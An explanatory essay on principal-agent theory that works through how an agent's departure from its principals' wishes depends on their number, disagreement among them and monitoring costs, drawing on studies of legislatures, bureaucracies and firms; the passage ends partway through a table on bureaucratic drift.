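# How an Agent's Departure from Its Principals' Wishes Changes with Their Number and the Cost of Monitoring

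## What drift is and how it is measured

An agency relationship exists when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal. A legislator acts for voters, a manager for shareholders, a physician for a patient, and an AI system for the people who use it. Economists began to model this relationship formally in the 1970s, and political scientists later applied the models to legislatures and government departments. In these models, the agent may want something other than what the principal wants, and usually knows more about how the work is going. Very powerful agents tend to have a great many principals, most of whom never see the work. But a large group of principals also disagrees more within itself, so some care is needed before concluding that these agents stray further than one who answers to a single attentive employer.

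### One owner and one roofer

A homeowner hires a roofer and leaves for work. When she returns, the roof looks finished, but she cannot see whether the roofer carefully sealed the joints under the tiles. The next storm will not tell her for certain, because careful work sometimes leaks and careless work sometimes holds. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, calls this hidden action, where the principal does not observe what the agent did and the result depends partly on chance. If chance played no part, the homeowner could infer from a dry ceiling that the roofer had been careful.

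Now suppose the roofer reports that the rafters were rotten and replaces them. The owner can see the new rafters but cannot tell whether the old ones needed replacing. This problem is called hidden information. The agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one. Physicians and company managers present both problems at once. Shareholders, for example, cannot follow in detail whether each of a manager's decisions was sound.

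The owner has two remedies, monitoring and sanctions. Monitoring is any effort to learn what the agent did or why, such as paying a surveyor to inspect the joints. A sanction is a loss that the agent suffers for a detected departure. The owner can withhold the last instalment, sue, or warn the neighbours. A politician might be removed from office, and an AI system might be retrained. The monitoring burden is the total effort needed to detect departures of a given size or frequency. It is small for one roof but large for a roofer with two hundred jobs a year.

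Even inaccurate monitoring can be useful. In Arrow's treatment, a second observation improves the contract whenever it carries some information about the action that the outcome alone does not. Observing the agent over many jobs also helps. Arrow describes a result by the economist Roy Radner in which the principal keeps a running total of outcomes and imposes a severe penalty if the total ever falls too far below what diligent work would produce. Because luck averages out, a shirking agent is certain to incur the penalty eventually, while a diligent one very probably never will.

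Real arrangements are less tidy than the models. Arrow himself noted that a physician's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers, that superiors judge executives on criteria nobody could have written down beforehand, and that much of the discipline the models attribute to money comes from professional ethics and reputation.

### Drift and preference spread

Drift is the distance between what the agent does and the position its principals collectively prefer. An agent that stays at the same distance from its principals for thirty years is drifting the whole time, even though the word suggests movement. *Measuring representation* (Louwerse and Andeweg, 2020) makes a similar distinction for legislatures between the static question of how alike voters' and representatives' positions are and the dynamic question of responsiveness.

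Drift from the principals' wishes "taken together" is hard to measure when the principals disagree. Suppose three people own the house jointly and would like to spend 0, 5 and 10 thousand dollars on the roof. The roofer does 7 thousand dollars' worth of work. That differs from what the owners wanted by 7, 2 and 3 thousand dollars, and the average of the squared differences is (49 + 4 + 9)/3 = 20.67. Only part of that figure is due to the roofer, because the owners wanted different amounts and no choice could have matched them all.

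Write a for the action, x for each principal's preferred point and m for the mean of those points. Then:

average of (a − x)² = (a − m)² + average of (x − m)²

This is because each distance a − x equals (a − m) + (m − x). When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because the distances from a mean sum to zero. This leaves the squared drift plus the variance of the principals' preferences. For the roof, m is 5, so the squared drift is (7 − 5)² = 4 and the variance is (25 + 0 + 25)/3 = 16.67, for a total of 20.67. About four fifths of the dissatisfaction comes from preference spread, the differences among the owners, which no choice of a could remove.

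If two more owners join, one who would spend 15 thousand dollars and one who would like to take 5 thousand out of the repair fund (a preference of −5), the mean is still 5. A roofer who does exactly 5 thousand dollars' worth of work now has no drift, yet the average squared distance is 50, more than double what it was when he overspent for three owners. A larger and more varied group can thus be less satisfied with an agent who has not drifted than a smaller group is with one who has. The number of owners alone has no effect. If the roofer overspends by the same amount for six owners, two at each of the original points, the squared drift is still 4 and the variance is still 16.67.

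The split is exact only when distances are squared and drift is measured from the mean. Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2013), in *Representation*, note that scholars usually take either the mean or the median opinion as the one a representative ought to represent, and the two can differ. If the owners want 0, 5 and 25, the median is 5 and the mean is 10, so an agent at 5 has a drift of 0 from the median and 5 from the mean. Bartels and colleagues also list people whose views may get extra weight in practice, including attentive citizens, the incumbent's own partisans and the affluent. An agent who faithfully follows one of these groups still drifts from the principals as a whole.

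A deeper objection is that drift should not be measured against preferences at all. A good physician sometimes overrules what the patient first asks for, and some political theorists hold that representatives should act as trustees, using their own judgement, rather than as delegates who vote as their constituents would. Bartels and colleagues choose preferences over interests because any estimate of people's "true" interests would need heroic and politically contentious assumptions. That seems right for measurement, but it means that drift is not necessarily a fault, since some agents depart from their principals' wishes because they know better.

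### A baseline with one principal

How far an agent drifts should depend on what it gains and what it risks by drifting. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers and functions chosen for simplicity.

Let d be the size of the departure. The agent gains g·d from it; for the roofer, g might be his profit on each extra thousand dollars of needless work. With probability p the principal detects the departure, and the agent then loses k·d²/2, where k is the severity of the sanction. The square makes the penalty grow faster than the offence, so that a departure twice as large costs four times as much. The agent's expected net gain is

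g·d − p·k·d²/2.

A little more departure adds g per unit to the gain and p·k·d per unit to the expected penalty. The agent goes on until the two are equal, at

d = g/(p·k).

With g = 2, the agent chooses these departures:

| Chance of detection, p | d with a mild sanction (k = 2) | d with a severe sanction (k = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 2.5 |
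| 0.05 | 20 | 5 |

Halving either the chance of detection, p, or the severity of the sanction, k, doubles the departure, d. Because only the product of p and k matters, a principal who detects a quarter of departures and punishes severely gets the same result (d = 1) as one who detects them all and punishes mildly. The same drop in p increases the departure more when p is already low. With the mild sanction, a fall in p from 1.00 to 0.95 adds about 0.05 to the departure, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 adds 10.

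The penalty k cannot exceed what the agent has to lose, which limits how far harsh penalties can replace more expensive monitoring. Arrow similarly argues that making the agent bear all the risk would preserve incentives, but fails when the risks are large relative to the agent's wealth. For example, nobody can hold a corporation's president responsible for every swing in its income.

The result also depends on the functions assumed for detection and sanctions. Large departures are often easier to detect than small ones. If the chance of detection is q·d instead of a constant, and q·d stays below one, the agent chooses d = √(2g/(3·q·k)), and halving q raises the departure by only 41 per cent. A flat sanction has a larger effect. If an agent faces the same dismissal for a small departure as for a large one, with the same chance of detection, it has no reason to stop at a moderate one, so it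 either doesn't depart at all or departs as far as it can. If the principal misreads the evidence and punishes good work, more monitoring and harsher sanctions can make matters worse.

Principals can also get a small d by finding an agent with a small g. A roofer who takes pride in honest estimates hardly needs a surveyor. So when an agent does not drift, the reason may be good selection rather than good control.

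The formula d = g/(p·k) does not include the number of principals, so that number can affect d only by changing g, p or k. For example, if each of many owners leaves the inspection to the others (free-riding), p falls.

### Three meanings of "more principals"

Which of those quantities changes depends on what people mean by "more principals", and they mean at least three things.

Multiple principals may form a group that decides jointly. For example, the thirty owners of flats in a building vote on a roofer's contract and together hire, pay or dismiss him. Shareholders at an annual meeting and voters electing a single legislator also decide jointly. For legislators, the relevant number is constituency size, the number of residents per elected representative. This differs from district magnitude, the number of seats that voters fill in one electoral district. A district with 500,000 residents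 and five seats has a magnitude of five and a constituency size of 100,000.

Several principals can also set separate rewards or penalties for the same agent, without consulting one another. The owners pay the roofer, an insurer may refuse to cover the building unless the roof meets its standard, and the city inspector can stop the work. Economists call this common agency, and a standard example is a government department that answers to both a president and a legislature. Each new principal of this kind adds another set of incentives, which may conflict with the existing ones, whereas a thirty-first flat owner adds only one more vote.

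An agent may also serve people who have no control over the agent. Tenants, for example, live under the roof but did not hire the roofer and cannot dismiss him. Whether they count as principals depends on the definition. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, requires that the agent be subject to the other person's control or right to control, which excludes the tenants. The economist Stephen Ross's 1973 definition requires only that the agent act "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" the principal, which would include them. Arrow goes further and treats the victim of a car accident as the driver's principal, and society as the polluter's. The wider usage is better for studying the effect of the number of principals, because a definition that requires control would exclude the people who have the least of it.

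Counting tenants as principals can change the measured drift. In the earlier example, the three owners want 0, 5 and 10 thousand dollars spent. Adding three tenants who each want 10 thousand spent raises the mean from 5 to 7.5. A roofer who spends 5, exactly the owners' mean, now has a drift of 2.5 from the mean of all six, and he has no incentive to reduce it. The roofer who spends 7, who was overspending relative to the owners' mean, now has a drift of only 0.5.

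The people who know what an agent does may also differ from those who can sanction it. Voters can remove a politician but may know little about what the politician does. The Cambridge chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* observes that the news media are well informed but have no formal power to sanction. In the baseline model, p then depends on one group of people and k on another, and either can fail on its own.

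### What the available measures capture

To measure drift directly, a researcher needs the agent's action and the principals' preference on the same scale. Bartels and colleagues note that researchers seldom have this. The pioneering study, by Warren Miller and Donald Stokes in 1963, correlated the votes of 116 members of the US Congress with the attitudes of samples of their constituents. Even with a strong correlation, the whole legislature could be well to the right or left of the public. Bartels and colleagues face the same limit in their analysis of 1875 to 2010, which relates summary scores of legislators' votes to their districts' votes for president, measured in different units. Researchers can use such data to tell whether more conservative districts get more conservative representatives, but not whether a given representative votes as the district would like.

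Congruence comes closer to measuring drift. A legislator's vote is congruent if it agrees with the majority opinion of the district on the same question. *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka 2025) compares votes with opinion by using state laws that opponents later forced to a referendum, so that legislators and their constituents voted on the same text. The method yields 4,192 legislators' votes on 33 laws in 10 states. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents* (Matsusaka 2025) reports that 66 per cent of these votes were congruent, compared with the 50 per cent that random voting would give. The referendum came some months after the legislators voted, so their votes are compared with what constituents thought after hearing the campaign. Laws that reach a referendum are also more controversial than most.

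Congruence is a yes-or-no measure, so it doesn't capture how far off a vote was, but it does separate drift from preference spread. A legislator who votes yes in a district that favours the law by 52 to 48 counts as congruent. Matsusaka mentions an alternative measure, the gap between the vote (1 for yes) and the share in favour (0.52). Here the gap is 0.48, the share of constituents on the losing side, so this measure mixes preference spread with drift.

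Drift is different from responsiveness, which is the slope that relates agents' actions to principals' opinions. In Matsusaka's example, two governments both start with a minimum wage of $11. Citizens under government A move from wanting $10 to wanting $11, and A does nothing, so its drift falls from $1 to zero without any response. Citizens under government B move from wanting $8 to wanting $9, and B raises the wage to $12. B has responded perfectly, but its drift is still $3. When Matsusaka computed responsiveness and congruence for each law in each legislative chamber, 66 comparisons in all, the more responsive groups were not reliably the more congruent ones.

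Other common measures only stand in for drift, with varying success:

- Contact, meaning how often constituents meet, write to or hear from their representative, belongs on the monitoring side. It may raise the chance of detection, but a legislator can answer every letter and still vote against the people who wrote.
- Approval follows the total distance between agent and principals, spread included. Suppose owners approve of any roofer within 5 thousand dollars of their own figure. A roofer at 5 satisfies all three owners at 0, 5 and 10, but only three of the five once the owners at −5 and 15 join, so approval drops from 100 to 60 per cent with no drift in either case. Approval also moves with events that the agent did not cause.
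- Public spending per head reveals drift only if the researcher knows what residents wanted to spend. High spending in a small district may be waste, or it may be what the voters asked for.
- Money lost to theft or fraud is much better, because nearly all principals agree that the right amount is zero. Preference spread all but vanishes, and the loss itself is the drift, at least in that one respect. The weakness lies in the records: auditors find only part of what is missing, so a rise in recorded losses can mean more theft or better auditors.

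## Why many principals monitor less than one would

A surveyor's report on a roof is equally useful to every owner of the building, whoever pays for it. Suppose thirty people own flats there, the report costs $600, and each owner would save $100 if it showed that the roofer had padded his bill. A sole owner of the building would save $3,000 and would order the report. None of the thirty has a reason to order it alone, because they would pay $600 to save $100. Even if the report cost only $60, each owner would rather a neighbour paid for it.

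The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when everyone in a group enjoys a good whether or not they contributed to it, the group will provide too little of it, and larger groups will usually fall further short. Each member of a larger group gets a smaller fraction of the total benefit, so any one member is less likely to gain enough to cover the whole cost. Adam Smith had the same worry about companies in 1776. As *Firm Performance and the Nature of Agency Problems in Insiders-controlled Firms* recounts, he doubted that the managers of joint stock companies would watch over the business as anxiously as partners watch over their own. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that dispersed shareholding was an inefficient form of ownership.

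### Two committees and one bureau

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, analyses a case in which two principals want the same thing from their agent, so any loss of control comes from there being two of them. The principals are legislative committees, and the agent is a government bureau that carries out a project. The project costs D = θ − ξ, where θ is what it would cost if the bureau made no effort to economise and ξ is the saving from its effort. Everyone can see D, but only the bureau knows θ, so a committee that sees a high cost cannot tell whether the project is difficult or the bureau is lax.

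Events happen in this order:

1. The bureau learns θ.
2. Each committee decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to pay C for an audit. An audit reveals θ with probability π and otherwise reveals nothing.
3. Both committees see the result of any audit. Gailmard takes this from the political scientist Joel Aberbach, who observed that congressional committees keep track of one another's oversight.
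4. Each committee separately offers the bureau rewards that depend on D. These are favours or public embarrassment rather than money, because a legislature can set only one budget for a bureau.
5. The bureau chooses its effort.

It is easiest to start from the end. The committees bear shares s1 and s2 of each dollar the project costs. The bureau's effort costs it e(ξ), where e′ is the cost of a little more effort and e″ is the rate at which that cost climbs. If the committees knew θ and acted as one, they would ask for effort up to the point where another dollar saved costs the bureau as much as it is worth to them:

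e′ = s1 + s2 (first best).

If they do not know θ, a bureau with an easy project can claim that it was hard and collect a reward for effort it never made. To remove that temptation the committees have to leave some surplus to bureaus with easy projects, and this surplus grows with the effort they demand on harder ones. A single uninformed principal therefore settles for less effort:

e′ = s1 + s2 − (F/f)·e″ (one principal).

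Here F is the probability that θ lies below the value in question, and f is the probability density at that value. When F/f is large, many bureaus with easier projects could exaggerate, so demanding effort at that value of θ is expensive. With two uninformed committees making separate offers, the condition becomes

e′ = s1 + s2 − 2(F/f)·e″ (two principals).

The information term has doubled. Each committee reduces the effort it asks for to save on the surplus, and ignores that the other committee also loses when the bureau does less.

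Suppose, for illustration, that e(ξ) = ξ²/2, the two committees together bear the whole cost, and every value of θ in its range is equally likely. For a project whose θ is 0.2 above the lowest possible value, effort is 1 in the first best, 0.8 with one uninformed principal and 0.6 with two.

An audit that reveals θ can eliminate the distortion. In the most efficient equilibrium, two committees that know θ obtain first-best effort even though they still make separate offers. The remaining problem is getting one of them to pay for the audit.

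### The costs at which nobody audits

Suppose an audit always works (π = 1) and each committee gains X when both learn θ. A committee will pay for the audit alone only if its cost, C, is less than X, but the two together gain 2X. If C lies between X and 2X, neither committee audits, although both would gain by splitting the cost. For example, if X = 10, neither orders an audit that costs 15, even though it would bring them 20 in total. One committee would be willing to buy the audit alone if it cost less than 10, and an audit that cost more than 20 would exceed their combined gain.

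Gailmard also allows for a private benefit Z that only the auditing committee receives, such as press coverage for fighting waste. This moves the range up, to between X + Z and 2X + Z, without changing its width.

He stops at two principals. Extending the range to n is simple arithmetic on his case, not a result of his. Leaving Z aside, a principal who gains X will pay alone if C is below X, while all n together would gain from any audit costing less than nX. Everything from X to nX goes unbought. What this means for a growing group depends on what happens to X:

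- If each new principal brings a stake of the same size, X stays put and the upper end climbs. The group misses more and more audits that would be worth having, but a lone principal would not have bought those either.
- If a fixed total stake B is split n ways, X is B/n and the range runs from B/n up to B. Now the lower end falls, and the group loses audits that a single owner would have bought.

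When audits are imperfect, a second one may be worth having in case the first fails. Suppose each committee would gain G from learning θ, and an audit reveals θ with probability π. The first audit is then worth πG to each committee, and the second only π(1 − π)G. Gailmard shows that the range of costs at which the committees audit too little widens as audits become more reliable. Its total width is (π + π²)G when π is at most one half and (2π − π²)G above that. The range widens because a more reliable audit brings a larger benefit to the committee that did not pay for it, which the committee deciding whether to pay ignores.

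Better audits can even leave the committees worse off. Let G = 100 and C = 20, again with invented numbers:

| | π = 0.72 | π = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a second audit to each committee | 20.16 | 18.75 |
| Audits bought | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that the committees learn θ | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Joint gain after audit costs | 144.3 | 130 |

When audits have a reliability of 0.72, the second audit is just worth its price and both committees audit, but at 0.75 it no longer is, and one committee stops. Two audits at the higher reliability would have brought a joint gain of 147.5, but neither committee will pay for the second. A single audit makes up the loss only once reliability reaches about 0.82. Better audits can cause this loss only when they are cheap enough that both committees were already auditing. When audits succeed less than half the time, improving them never hurts the committees in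 their most efficient equilibrium.

In the model, making oversight a larger part of a committee's job worsens the problem by widening the range further, because the other committee shares the benefits of oversight but not those of the committee's other work. As suggestive evidence, Gailmard cites Aberbach's finding that specialised oversight committees in Congress had the least developed networks of informants.

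The result depends on information passing freely between the principals. If committees could keep their findings to themselves, each could expect to learn less from the other's audit. The result also depends on information being costly. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that legislators can wait for interest groups to complain, which costs them almost nothing. Gailmard suggests that the two views are compatible if interest groups do not know θ. That is plausible for the internal costs of a project, but less so for the closing of a post office.

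### The volunteer's dilemma

When either committee would be willing to pay for monitoring alone, Gailmard mostly assumes that exactly one of them does, though each would prefer that the other did. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), which studies a game in which every member of a group benefits if at least one of them pays a cost, and everyone loses if nobody does. He connected it with the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had described among bystanders to an emergency.

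Let an audit cost C and be worth v to each of n principals, with C less than v. Suppose that they cannot agree on who should audit, and that each abstains with the same probability q. Auditing gives a principal v − C for certain. Abstaining gives v unless all the other n − 1 abstain too, which is worth v(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Principals will mix between the two only if both are equally good, so

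C = v·q^(n−1), or q = (C/v)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that all n principals abstain is q^n, which equals (C/v)^(n/(n−1)). The table shows this chance when an audit costs half of what it is worth to each principal. The last column uses the result in the baseline formula d = g/(p·k), with g = k = 2, assuming that any audit always detects a departure.

| Principals (n) | Chance that a given one audits | Chance that nobody audits | Drift (d) |
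|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.497 | 1.99 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Most of the increase in drift comes with the first few principals. Going from one to three raises drift by more than half, while going from ten to a hundred raises it by about 7 per cent. Drift never exceeds 2, however many principals there are. This limit depends on the cost of an audit. With a very large group, drift approaches 1/(1 − C/v) times its level under one principal. That is 1.11 times if an audit costs a tenth of what it is worth to each principal, and ten times if it costs nine tenths.

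The table probably overstates the increase, because it treats v as fixed. An agent who departs further does more damage, so an audit is worth more to each principal and more of them volunteer.

The game also has equilibria in which one particular principal always audits and the rest never do. That principal keeps auditing because nobody else would step in, and the others have no reason to audit because someone already does. Detection is then certain, whatever the size of the group. A group can settle into such an equilibrium if something singles out one member, such as living on the top floor, having chaired the owners' association, or having done the last audit. This seems more likely in a small group, though a large one may have a recognised watchdog.

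Real groups also seem to do better than the symmetric equilibrium predicts. In experiments, people volunteer more often than predicted, and although individuals do hold back more in larger groups, it is much less clear that larger groups fail more often. *Let George Do It* notes that it is easy to find examples of large groups overcoming free-riding, and Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke cite empirical and theoretical work in which larger groups cooperate more. This can happen when volunteers share the work, so that each has less to do when more of them turn up. I therefore trust the direction of the first few rows more than the exact numbers.

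### Dividing a fixed stake

In the table, each principal stands to gain v however many others there are. That fits a harm that falls on everyone separately, such as a polluted water supply. But when the money comes from a common fund, as when a manager wastes $1 million of a company's money, the loss per shareholder shrinks as the number of shareholders grows.

Suppose an audit costs 10 and would save the owners 100 in total, divided equally. A single owner would audit. With two owners, each would gain 50, and in the symmetric equilibrium the chance that nobody audits is only 4 per cent. It rises to 42 per cent with five owners and 89 per cent with nine. In the baseline formula, drift rises from 1 with a single owner to 1.7 with five and 8.9 with nine. From ten owners on, each share is no larger than the cost of the audit, so nobody gains by paying for it alone, even if the owners can agree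 on a volunteer. The threat of detection then no longer restrains the agent at all.

### Evidence from firms

Companies offer a partial test of this, because a firm whose only shareholder is also its manager has no conflict between owner and manager. Ang, Cole and Lin (2000), in *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure*, used such firms as the benchmark for a sample of 1,708 small US corporations. They measured agency costs by operating expenses per dollar of sales and by sales per dollar of assets. These costs were higher when an outsider ran the firm or when it had more shareholders who were not managers, and lower when the manager owned more of it.

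Free-riding would explain the last of these findings, but so might the manager's smaller stake in the firm. When a firm has many outside shareholders, its manager usually owns less of it and so bears less of the cost of any waste. In the baseline formula, drift could be higher because g is larger rather than because p is smaller.

Another report titled *Agency Costs and Ownership Structure* (So, 2005) used the same survey and disputed part of this. Firms run by their owners did not differ significantly from firms run by outsiders on the same two ratios. In simple averages, firms in which no person or family held a majority even looked more efficient. But in a regression that controlled for size, industry, age and bank borrowing, a large number of non-manager shareholders was again associated with lower efficiency. The two studies agree on the effect of the number of shareholders, though a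 new sample would have provided stronger support than a second analysis of the same survey.

In *Empirical Evidence on Ownership Structure, Management Control and Agency Costs*, Gogineni, Linn and Yadav (2011) studied a much larger sample of more than 250,000 British companies. Among private firms, they found that agency costs were higher in those owned by several families or by holding companies than in those owned by one person or family. They related each year's accounts to ownership in an earlier year, to reduce the risk that performance was shaping ownership. Because they compared types of ownership, their result does not show the effect of one additional shareholder. They also mention contrary evidence from Nagar, Petroni and Wolfenzon, who found that firms with shared ownership in the US survey earned a higher return on their assets.

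Refuse collection in Norway allows a neater comparison because two theories predict opposite results. One holds that the main danger is a manager nobody monitors, so a company owned jointly by several municipalities should perform worse than one with a single public owner. The other holds that the main danger is politicians using the company to win votes, so joint ownership should help by reducing each politician's influence. Sørensen (2008), in *Does Public Ownership Impair Efficiency in Norwegian Refuse Collection?*, found that dispersed municipal ownership impaired efficiency, as the first theory predicts.

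None of these studies measures monitoring directly. They infer it from costs and output, which also vary for other reasons. For example, an owner who pays himself a generous salary raises his firm's operating expenses without cheating anyone.

### Large shareholders

A given number of shareholders will monitor least when their shares are equal. In the example where an audit costs 10 and saves 100, a shareholder with 30 per cent of the company gains 30 and will pay for the audit alone, whether ten people or a million hold the rest. The audit then depends on the size of the largest stake, not the number of shareholders.

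The large shareholder still buys less monitoring than a sole owner would. Suppose monitoring comes in degrees, and a detection chance of p costs c·p²/2. Someone with a share a of a total stake B gains a·B·p from monitoring, so their best choice is p = a·B/c, as long as that is below one. A 30 per cent shareholder therefore buys 30 per cent of the detection chance that a sole owner would, and drift in the baseline formula is 3.3 times as high as under a sole owner. Smaller shareholders add nothing, because detection beyond that level costs more than it is worth to them. If n shareholders hold equal stakes, the detection chance is 1/n of the sole owner's, and drift rises in proportion to n.

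A large shareholder may also want something different from the others. *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* weighs the incentive that comes with a large stake against the danger that its holder becomes entrenched, for instance by blocking a takeover that would raise the firm's value. The manager may then follow the large shareholder's wishes closely while departing from those of the shareholders as a whole.

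A second large shareholder can restrain the first. In the British data, Gogineni and colleagues found lower agency costs where the largest shareholder held less than half of the equity than where it held between 50 and 75 per cent. Costs were also lower when the second-largest stake was bigger. The published version of their study, *Vertical and Horizontal Agency Problems in Private Firms* (2021), also found this benefit in a sample of over 42,000 firms. So adding a second powerful owner can reduce drift, even if dividing ownership among thousands increases it.

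Results for large listed companies are less encouraging. Singh and Davidson concluded in *Agency costs, ownership structure and corporate governance mechanisms* that large outside shareholdings may do little to reduce agency costs in such companies. Pandey and Sahu (2021) followed 91 Indian manufacturers from 2011 to 2018 and found that majority owners neither improved efficiency nor held down discretionary spending.

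### Hired monitors

The thirty flat owners could more simply vote for a levy of $20 each and hire the surveyor together. Each then pays $20 to save $100. If everyone has to contribute, the group will buy any audit that costs less than the total it saves, just as a sole owner would, and the number of owners no longer matters. This works only if the group can make its members pay, as an owners' association can. Gailmard suggests that Congress may have been solving a problem of this kind when it greatly expanded its committees' staff in 1946. He also mentions that party leaders might make each committee do its share of the work.

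But the surveyor is an agent too. He may skip the attic, or go easy on a roofer who sends him customers, and each owner would rather someone else checked on him. Hiring a monitor helps only if he is easier to check than the roofer, perhaps because he could lose his professional licence or because a second surveyor can quickly verify his report.

Sometimes an outsider monitors for its own reasons. A bank that has lent to a company wants its money back, so it checks the accounts without the shareholders having to organise anything. Ang and colleagues found somewhat lower agency costs in firms that banks monitored more closely. But So found in the same survey that bank monitoring reduced efficiency overall, possibly because a firm that depends on a single lender pays more to refinance.

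## How competing instructions weaken an agent's incentives

The thirty flat owners agreed about what they wanted from the roofer. In common agency, several principals separately reward or punish the same agent, and they may want different things. The insurer wants a roof that survives gales, the city inspector wants fireproof materials, and the owners mostly want a low bill.

### Separate offers to one agent

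Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, built a general model of the problem. The agent takes an action that no principal can see. The action changes the odds of various outcomes, which all the principals can see, and a given outcome may be worth a lot to one principal and nothing to another. Events happen in this order:

1. Each principal, without consulting the others, announces what it will pay or charge the agent after each possible outcome.
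2. The agent adds up these offers and either refuses the work or picks the action it likes best.
3. The outcome occurs and everyone settles up.

Because the agent cares only about the total, any principal can cancel the others' offers with its own and set whatever total it likes. In equilibrium, no principal wants to change the total, however differently they value the outcomes. The principals therefore never overpay for the action they get, since any one of them could switch to a cheaper total that produced the same action and keep the saving.

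They may still get the wrong action. Bernheim and Whinston show that separate offers generally do as well as joint ones only if a united group would have lost nothing from being unable to see the action. In the standard version of the model, this happens if the agent's favourite action is also the one that is best for the principals together, or if the agent does not care which action it takes. It also happens if the agent does not mind risk, because a united group could then make the agent bear the full consequences of its choices. Otherwise the group already loses something to hidden action, and making separate offers adds a second loss. (An agent with only a few distinct actions can be an exception, if one of them is much better for the principals than the rest.)

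When the hidden action is how hard the agent works, the second loss is usually too little effort. Each of the J principals weighs only 1/J of the gain from a little more effort against the whole cost of encouraging it.

In this model, Bernheim and Whinston count principals by the number of separate offers. They treat a company's shareholders, who settle the manager's pay collectively, as a single principal even when the shareholders disagree. A creditor who negotiates separately is a second principal.

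### Why each principal weakens the total reward

The economist Avinash Dixit brought this kind of analysis to government. *The Making of Economic Policy* (Dixit, 1998) treats many apparently inefficient practices as reasonable attempts to cope with opportunism and unequal information. A compact version of the calculation appears in *Incentives for Effort* (2009), lecture notes from Dixit's Princeton University course *Economics of Uncertainty*. In the notes, two principals each care about a different task. A single task shared by n principals leads to the same formula and makes the reason for it easier to see.

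Let the agent's effort be x. Output equals x plus random noise with variance σ². Effort costs the agent kx²/2, where k, which earlier stood for the severity of a sanction, now stands for the cost of effort. A unit of output is worth bᵢ to principal i, and these values add up to 1. Each principal i offers the agent a fixed fee and a bonus of sᵢ per unit of output, and the bonuses add up to a total rate s. A higher s exposes the agent to more risk. The cost to the agent of bearing this risk is rσ²s²/2, where r is its risk aversion.

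1. The agent works until a little more effort costs as much as it earns, so kx = s and x = s/k.
2. If a principal raises its bonus slightly, output rises by 1/k for each unit of increase. After paying its own bonus on the extra output, the principal gains (bᵢ − sᵢ)/k.
3. The principal also pays more on the output it was already getting, but it can cut the fixed fee by the same amount, so this costs it nothing.
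4. The agent now bears more risk and will refuse the work unless someone compensates it. The compensation comes to rσ²s, and the principal that raised its bonus has to pay all of it.
5. The principal stops where the gain equals that cost, at sᵢ = bᵢ − r·k·σ²·s.

Adding this up over n principals gives s = 1 − n·r·k·σ²·s, or

s = 1/(1 + n·r·k·σ²).

A single principal would offer an incentive of 1/(1 + r·k·σ²). So n uncoordinated principals together offer the incentive that one principal would offer an agent n times as risk-averse. The information term in Gailmard's model of two committees doubled for a similar reason.

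The table uses r·k·σ² = 0.25. The joint gain is the value of output minus the costs of effort and risk, scaled so that the single principal's result is 100.

| Principals (n) | Total bonus rate (s) | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 97 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 86 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 37 |

Adding a second principal does little harm, because a bonus rate slightly off the best one works almost as well. With twenty principals, however, the agent has hardly any reason to make an effort.

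In the fourth step, each principal undercuts the others' rewards, because a principal that cuts its bonus keeps all the savings on risk but loses only its own share of the output. Even a principal with no stake in the output (bᵢ = 0) does best with a negative bonus, paying the agent when output is low and collecting when output is high. In effect, it sells the agent insurance against the others' incentives and charges for it through a lower fixed fee. In the two-task version, with the same numbers, each principal offers a bonus of 0.83 on its own task, slightly more than the 0.80 they would have agreed on. But each also offers −0.17 on the other's task, which brings the total on each task down to 0.67.

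Disagreement has no further effect on the total bonus. Suppose one of two principals values a unit of output at 3 and the other at −2, for a combined value that is still 1. They offer bonuses of 2.83 and −2.17, which again total 0.67. If they valued it at 1 and −1, the bonuses would cancel and the agent would do whatever it found easiest.

The number of principals and the noise variance, σ², appear in the formula only as a product. Four principals who measure output with a quarter of the variance therefore offer the same total bonus, 0.80, as one principal with the original measure. If output revealed effort exactly, σ² would be zero and the number of principals would make no difference. Extra principals weaken the agent's incentives most where its work is hardest to judge.

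The fixed fees are the least realistic part of this model. A legislative committee can't charge an agency for relieving it of another committee's demands. In *Reform for Sale*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2023) study interest groups that lobby a policy-maker. They find that separate offers can reach an efficient result only if the policy-maker pays the groups that a reform hurts. When the policy-maker can't pay them, the result is inefficient and groups on the same side free-ride on one another.

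### What principals cannot agree to reverse

Weak incentives produce an agent that does too little. An agent with strong views may instead do a great deal that its principals did not ask for, and get away with it because they cannot agree on a response. In the late 1980s Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analysed this problem in American government. Congress and the president pass a law, and an agency carries it out. If the agency shifts the policy, restoring it takes another law, which Congress or the president can block if either prefers the new policy. The agency can therefore make any change that its principals cannot agree to reverse. Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift, meaning movement away from the law rather than distance from what the principals collectively prefer.

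Suppose the president wants a policy of 3 on some scale, one chamber wants 5 and the other wants 7. All three must agree to any new law. They settle on 5, but the agency wants 10. If the agency moves the policy to 8, all three would prefer 7, so they agree to move it there. If the agency moves it to 7, the second chamber has exactly what it wants and blocks any change. So the agency chooses 7. The mean of the three positions is 5, so the drift is 2.

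Adding a principal changes the result only if its position lies outside the existing range:

| Positions of the principals | Points they cannot agree to leave | Agency's choice | Mean position | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
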